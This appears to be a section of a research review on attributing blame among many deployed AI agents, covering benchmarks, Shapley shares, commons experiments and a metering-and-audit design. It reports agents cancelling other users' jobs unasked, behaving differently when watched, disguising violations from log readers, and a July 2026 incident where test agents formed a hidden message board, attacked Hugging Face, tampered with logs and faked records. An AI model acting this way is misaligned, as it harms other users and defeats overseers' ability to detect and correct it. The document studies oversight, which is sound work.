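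The poor results in earlier work come from flawed benchmarks rather than weak models, according to In and colleagues. This is only partly convincing, because their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement between experts may reflect how strict each one was. When Chen and colleagues' annotators each had to name one step, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 for naming the agent. That is far from perfect, but it suggests a single label is still informative.

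Agreement can be much higher when the question is broader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people who sorted failures on software tasks into categories reached an agreement of 0.93 on a similar scale. Another option is to identify a region of the log likely to contain the error instead of a single step, as a method mentioned in *RecordRoute* (2026) does.

### Planting errors to get certain answers

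Researchers can avoid relying on experts' judgement by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the responsible agent and step are known.

Planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. In runs from one agent system, BLADE identified the right step in 81% of those with planted errors but only 31% of those that failed naturally. The planted-error runs were often short, which explains some of the gap.

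Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another reason in two other systems from Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that looked only at the words in each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error because of how the researchers had inserted the error. Models trained on these runs found nearly every error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

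On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, the word classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same overall accuracy, 50%, for completely different reasons:

| | Planted errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |

Some scores can also hide false accusations. On a third benchmark, Aegis, a method that blamed every agent scored 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. But the first method named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1. A company that used the partial-credit score to choose a method for deciding which agents to punish could end up with one that accuses every agent.

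### Dividing the blame

Several agents often contribute to a failure, so naming only one is too crude. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared ways of giving each agent a share of the blame. These methods all depend on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if some agents had acted as well as possible while the rest behaved as they did.

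Suppose a researcher, a writer and a checker produce a report. All three make mistakes, and the resulting failure costs $600. The report would have been right if the checker had done its job, or if the researcher and the writer had both done theirs.

The simplest measure is an agent's *counterfactual contribution*, the improvement from correcting that agent alone. It is $600 for the checker and zero for the researcher and the writer. The measure doesn't reflect that those two could have prevented the failure together.

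The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, takes such combinations into account. To calculate it, imagine correcting the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and note whose correction rescues the report:

| Order of correction | Correction that rescues the report |
|---|---|
| Researcher, writer, checker | Writer |
| Researcher, checker, writer | Checker |
| Writer, researcher, checker | Researcher |
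| Writer, checker, researcher | Checker |
| Checker, researcher, writer | Checker |
| Checker, writer, researcher | Checker |

The checker rescues the report in four of the six orders, so its share is $400. The researcher and the writer get $100 each. In general, if $v(S)$ is the improvement from correcting every agent in group $S$, agent $i$'s share among $n$ agents is

$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

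The shares always add up to the full loss. This can conflict with a strict rule against overblaming, under which no agent or group may receive more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote and all vote for the wrong option, again at a cost of $600. Changing one vote would make no difference, so the rule allows no blame for any of them. The Shapley value gives each agent $200, and any other method that divides the full $600 among them would also break the rule.

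Counterfactual contributions don't solve this problem, because they also add up to zero in the voting case and can add up to far too much in others. If any one of the three agents could have prevented the failure alone, each would be blamed for $600, for a total of $1,800.

The Shapley value can even penalise an agent for acting well. Suppose a two-agent team's earnings depend on whether the researcher is careful and whether the checker spends time on a full check:

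| | No full check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless researcher | $40 | $60 |
| Careful researcher | $100 | $70 |

If the researcher is careless, the checker should do the full check, which raises earnings by $20. But this also raises the checker's Shapley blame from $10 to $15, because half of the calculation is based on the case where the researcher is careful and the full check would have wasted $30. Triantafyllou and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so.

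They proved that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

- It divides the whole loss.
- It treats agents with equal contributions equally.
- It gives no blame to an agent that made no difference.
- It never gives an agent more blame for improving the result while the others' behaviour stays the same.

Their own compromise, *average participation*, never assigns more than the total loss but leaves some of it unassigned. In the voting example, each agent gets about $114, or $343 altogether. Under-assigning seems sensible when blame leads to a penalty, since it does less harm than charging an agent too much. But shares that are too small may not deter carelessness.

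All these calculations need information that logs don't contain, because logs record only what happened. Three agents have eight possible combinations of corrections, and 20 agents have more than a million. Researchers can rerun a failed task with one step changed, as *AgenTracer* does to label runs. Xia and colleagues object that changing one step often changes everything after it, so reruns can lead to different conclusions about what caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a method that reruns the task many times and ranks actions statistically across the runs, much as a regression on activity records compares many days.

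If the monitor is unsure how the agents behave, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest share of blame consistent with what is known. In their simulations, assigning blame from a best estimate of the agents' behavior typically led to overblaming. The cautious method never overblamed agents, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew.

### Mistakes and rule violations

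Most of the failures in these benchmarks resemble honest mistakes. According to *ReCast*, the error types in Who&When Pro concern perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. An agent that misreads "Braintree" as "Quincy" can ruin a task without breaking any rule. A collection of failed runs would also leave out cases where breaking a rule helped the task succeed, such as when an agent finds the right answer in a database it was forbidden to open.

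For many rules, a complete log makes attribution much easier than one would expect from the benchmark scores. In the running example, a log of each agent's server use would show which agent broke the rule, without anyone having to find a decisive step or work out what would have happened otherwise. Attribution is still hard when the rule concerns a joint result, as in the coin-tossing games that blame functions address, or when it requires something vague such as reasonable care.

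Deliberate violators may be harder to find than these scores suggest, because they can try to mislead whoever reads the log, for example by writing false explanations, splitting a forbidden action into several harmless-looking steps, or persuading another agent to take the last step. Xia and colleagues tested two methods designed to trace deliberately planted false information, and neither identified the right agent in more than 34% of ordinary failures, compared with 69% for AgentLocate. They argue that deliberate manipulation leaves traces that ordinary mistakes do not. A method that is good at finding mistakes may likewise be poor at finding agents that hide what they do, and its accuracy on these benchmarks does not show whether it is.

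## Overseeing many deployed AI agents

A company that keeps complete logs of its AI agents can often find out which one broke a rule, but many overseers have no such logs. A cloud provider may bill a department for all its agents together. A regulator can see the price in a market where sellers use pricing agents, but not how each agent arrived at its offer. In a shared codebase, the version history records who made each change, but changes that each worked alone can make the combined program fail. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation usually has logs only for its own agents.

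Some of these systems have already failed under the combined load. Willis and colleagues mention programs that competed to download language-model training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

### How AI agents treat a commons

Experiments on AI agents in a commons mostly build on GovSim, a simulation from Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a setup in which five agents, each running its own instance of the same language model, decide every month how much to harvest from a shared resource. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and only the largest models ever did so. Communication between the agents was key to their success.

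Newer models still run down a shared resource when it is scarce. In the electricity experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of one model together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from their reserve. They kept the reserve healthy when it could replenish at least that much, but when it could replenish at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have avoided this by cutting their demand a little, and their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the group's future supply. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion by Gemini but did not help GPT or Grok.

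Willis and colleagues looked at larger groups. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group, then tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the group's total earnings after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
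| Contributing enough to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated in the large groups. The result depends on the assumption that users copy whoever earns more, so it indicates a risk but does not predict what real users will do.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something closer to office work. Between four and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and all the agents drew on one overnight budget of tokens, the units in which providers bill for AI use. The budget could not cover every job, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. These are the average values of the completed work, as a share of the best possible:

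| Model | One agent for everybody | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that could not talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse, partly because they used tokens on jobs that never finished. Many agents also did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents that could talk, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

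GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A monitor who judged the agents by their joint result would therefore have seen nothing wrong, and might have preferred the teams that interfered.

Most of the damage in these experiments involved no rule-breaking, so preventing it is more useful than searching for culprits. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Teams with any version of the lead did better than teams without one. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everybody, but teams of 16 did not.

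### What differs from a human commons

Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas the mistakes of fishers who share a bay partly cancel because their boats, habits and information differ. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but their agents did not all settle on one road.

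Copies of the same model can also leave capacity idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.0 on average. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine got the same number, it fell to 5.1. In both cases, agents across all groups sent about 74% of their requests to the same resource, so the different numbers helped by making agents within a group choose differently. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, but Haiku agents all made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

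Most of the calculations for the running example assume that choices are independent, which is false when they are this similar. In that example, even a small correlation made widespread violations hard to see in the total.

AI agents are also easy to create, rename and retire. If each agent may use 10 units a day, an owner who wants 20 can split the work between two agents without either breaking the rule. An owner can also retire an agent after its first offence and start another with a clean record, which defeats graduated sanctions. Allowances should therefore be set per owner, however many agents the owner runs.

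Operators also have powers that a fisheries service lacks. They can log every action, decide which agents run when and where, and rerun an agent from a saved starting point with one thing changed. Rerunning gives imperfect evidence, because a model may act differently the second time and the outside world may have changed. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, rerunning improved attribution by only a few percentage points over a complete log.

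### How investigators counted 700 participants

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but some found a place to leave messages for one another. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

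The investigators had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name. The investigators had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript and flag agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack. The figure of 700 comes from those flags.

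To check whether the transcripts covered every agent involved, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one with no author in the transcripts. If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of the board's messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time.

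An earlier check had exposed a serious gap. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators' sample of messages included 15 about the attack, and they could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI later identified who wrote six of the 15, and about a quarter of the messages in a larger sample. The check is similar to nuclear accounting, where the board is the total and messages that can't be traced to an author are the material unaccounted for.

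The final records still had gaps:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's computing environment had reset. METR estimates that the records cover a little over 90% of activity on the board.
- Agents also communicated in other places, though apparently much less.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records that the agents had created. Those the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
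- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, which left out related incidents before and after.

Names were another difficulty because the agents chose their own. One agent accidentally posted as another, which led some agents to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which agent holds it. The investigators could usually identify the agent by tracing a message to a transcript.

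GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis is another source of doubt. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and its search for falsified records missed some known cases. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture. Having more copies of one model check the work may not help much, since they could miss the same things.

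A count can be nearly right even if some individual accusations are wrong. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 5% of innocent agents and missed 5% of participants. There would then be about 711 real participants, but about 24 of the 700 flagged agents would be innocent. An investigator would have to read an agent's transcript before acting against it.

Participation was also far too common for group testing to save any work. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, well above the 36.9% at which group testing can no longer guarantee fewer tests than checking every agent individually. About 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased model. This fits the evidence that copies of a model make correlated errors, although these agents were also recruiting one another.

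The investigators could attribute the attack to particular agents mainly because OpenAI had recorded each one's actions. Many agents tried to delete or edit the logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate system, and the investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry there. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of AI computing, or more than $300 for each agent on the board.

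### What to record and what it costs

An operator who wants to be able to attribute violations before an incident has several options. The entries in this table follow from how each measure works, not from trials on deployed AI agents:

| Measure | What the operator learns | Effect on privacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which owner is behind each action | Can link an owner's activity across services | Issuing identifiers and rejecting false ones |
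| Per-agent metering | How much each agent uses | Reveals when and how heavily each owner works | A meter and records for every agent |
| Randomised pools | Each pool's total and, over time, each agent's average use | Small at first, but grows as totals accumulate | Moving agents between servers |
| Random individual checks | Everything the chosen agents did | Exposes the work of whichever agents the lot picks | Reviewers' time |
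| Group limits | Nothing about individuals | None | Innocent agents lose service |

Identifiers make the other measures much more useful, since a meter reading or a failed check is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it concerns. The operator should issue them, because the names and keys that agents create for themselves do not identify an owner. To limit the loss of privacy, an owner could have a different identifier on each service, with only the issuer able to link them.

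Metering each agent is the best way to enforce a quota where it is easy to do, as it often is for server use. The meter can also trigger an automatic cut-off when an agent reaches its limit, so no one has to prove a violation afterwards. But metering only measures quantities, so it would not reveal that an agent had cancelled another user's job. If an agent persuaded a second agent to do its work, the usage would appear on the second agent's meter.

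Random individual checks can cover such conduct, and the channel-capacity result suggests that in large groups these checks can sustain cooperation where a single total cannot. The result assumes that agents care about future rewards and penalties. An AI agent may not, and its owner can replace it, so the penalty should fall on the owner. No one has tested whether random checks would deter the owners of AI agents in practice.

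Agents may also behave differently when they expect a check. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that training cannot rule this out, because developers can reward or penalise only the behaviour they observe. An agent that obeys a rule only when somebody might be watching therefore gets the same training feedback as one that always obeys it. The paper cites a study in which the best model could tell tests from real use fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

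An operator can partly get round this by logging everything and waiting until the end of the day to pick at random which agents to inspect. An agent then cannot tell while it is working whether anyone will read its log, so if it obeys whenever it might be watched, it has to obey every day. This works only for activity that the logs cover. Baum and colleagues point out that agents can choose their own tools and channels, and nobody had intended the message board in the OpenAI case to exist. They recommend making violations impossible instead of relying on agents to comply. That is sensible for a quota, but harder for a rule such as "do not mislead other users", which no hard limit can enforce.

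They also warn that repeatedly training a model on the violations developers catch selects for behavior that evades detection. This suggests keeping the results of random checks out of training so that the checks remain a fair test.

### A design for 10,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents on 100 servers and has a meter on each server but not on each agent. Honest agents use 10 units a day, as in the running example, and ten violators use 20. The agents are copies of one model, so besides their individual variation, they all use more on some days and less on others. This shared movement has a standard deviation of 0.5 units per agent. The company could combine the measures as follows:

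1. It gives every agent an identifier tied to an owner, and the daily allowance belongs to the owner.
2. Each night, it assigns the agents to servers at random, 100 to a server.
3. Each server stops accepting work once its agents have used 1,200 units that day.
4. At the end of each day, the company draws 100 agents by lot and reviews their full logs.
5. Before penalising an agent that the server totals point to, it meters that agent alone for a day and checks how much the agent had permission to use.

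The shared movement shifts a server's total by about 50 units, five times as much as one violator adds. But it shifts every server's total by about the same amount, so the company can remove it by subtracting the day's average across all servers. This would still work if half the agents ran on a different model with its own fluctuations, because random assignment would give every server a similar mix of the two.

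For each agent, the company then averages the remaining excess on the servers the agent used. After 30 days, this average is about 10 units for a violator and zero for an innocent agent, with a standard error of 1.9. If the company flags every agent above 5, it catches nearly all ten violators along with about 45 innocent agents, and it can tell them apart by metering those 55 or so agents individually. If each agent had stayed on one server, the company could have narrowed the search only to about ten servers, and it would have had to meter all of the roughly 1,000 agents on them.

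The server totals don't reliably reveal occasional or widespread violations. A violator that takes the extra 10 units on only one day in ten has an average excess of 1 unit and will almost always go undetected. Widespread violations are hidden because subtracting the average removes whatever the servers have in common. If a faulty update made a tenth of all agents take 10 units too many, every server would have about ten violators and none would stand out. The overall total would rise by 10,000 units, but that is only twice the standard deviation of the shared movement, so the company could easily mistake it for a busy day.

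Random checks are much better at catching a shared fault. If a tenth of the agents were affected, 100 checks would find about ten of them on the first day, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 30,000. But checks are slow to find rare violators. Each of the original ten would have an even chance of avoiding inspection for 69 days. Deterring an owner who gains 10 units a day with checks alone would require a penalty of at least 1,000 units.

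The limit of 1,200 units per server restricts the damage while the company investigates. Ordinary variation would almost never reach it. If every agent doubled its use at once, the limit would hold the total to 120,000 units instead of 200,000. Reaching the limit would also cut off any honest agents on the same servers.

Checking 1% of agents a day becomes intrusive over a year, because each agent has a 97% chance of at least one full inspection. At ten minutes each, the 100 daily checks would take about 17 hours of work. Cutting them to 20 would reduce the work to just over three hours a day and each agent's yearly chance of inspection to 52%. The company would still have an 88% chance of catching the shared fault on its first day.

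The server totals also reduce privacy somewhat. After a month of reshuffling, the company can estimate each agent's average use to within about 2 units, even though it never metered most of them. Any set of pools that can reveal a violator also reveals something about innocent agents.

This design follows from theory, and the numbers depend on assumptions that real agents may not meet. The most doubtful assumption is that violators behave the same way every day. Agents that communicate could also take turns breaking the rule, so that none has a high average. FedGT provides some evidence that pooling can limit sabotage, but it pooled participants in AI training rather than deployed agents, and it often failed to identify the saboteurs. A company could test the design by secretly telling a few of its own agents to exceed the limit and measuring how long it takes to find them.

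### When the agents belong to different organisations

The company in this example controls all the agents and servers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this *singular governance* and describes two other arrangements. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and none can act alone on the whole system. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

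When the five steps are applied to a federated system, each member can still meter and inspect its own agents. The operator of the shared platform can count requests, move agents between servers and set limits, if the agreement allows it. But random checks would require every member to open its logs, which may contain customers' data and trade secrets. The members could instead let an independent auditor draw a random sample of the logs and report only violations. They would need to agree to this beforehand, because a member whose agent is already under suspicion has a strong incentive to refuse.

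In an open environment, a service can limit traffic and block accounts, as Wikimedia did, but it cannot inspect a stranger's agent or be sure who owns it. The Gradient Institute lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. No single company can supply such standards, so standards bodies and governments need to develop them.

The power to stop agents and the records needed to identify them can be held by different organisations, as happened in the July attack. Hugging Face stopped the agents by cutting off their access on 13 July. OpenAI held the transcripts that later showed which agents had taken part, and the outside investigators could read them only because OpenAI allowed it.
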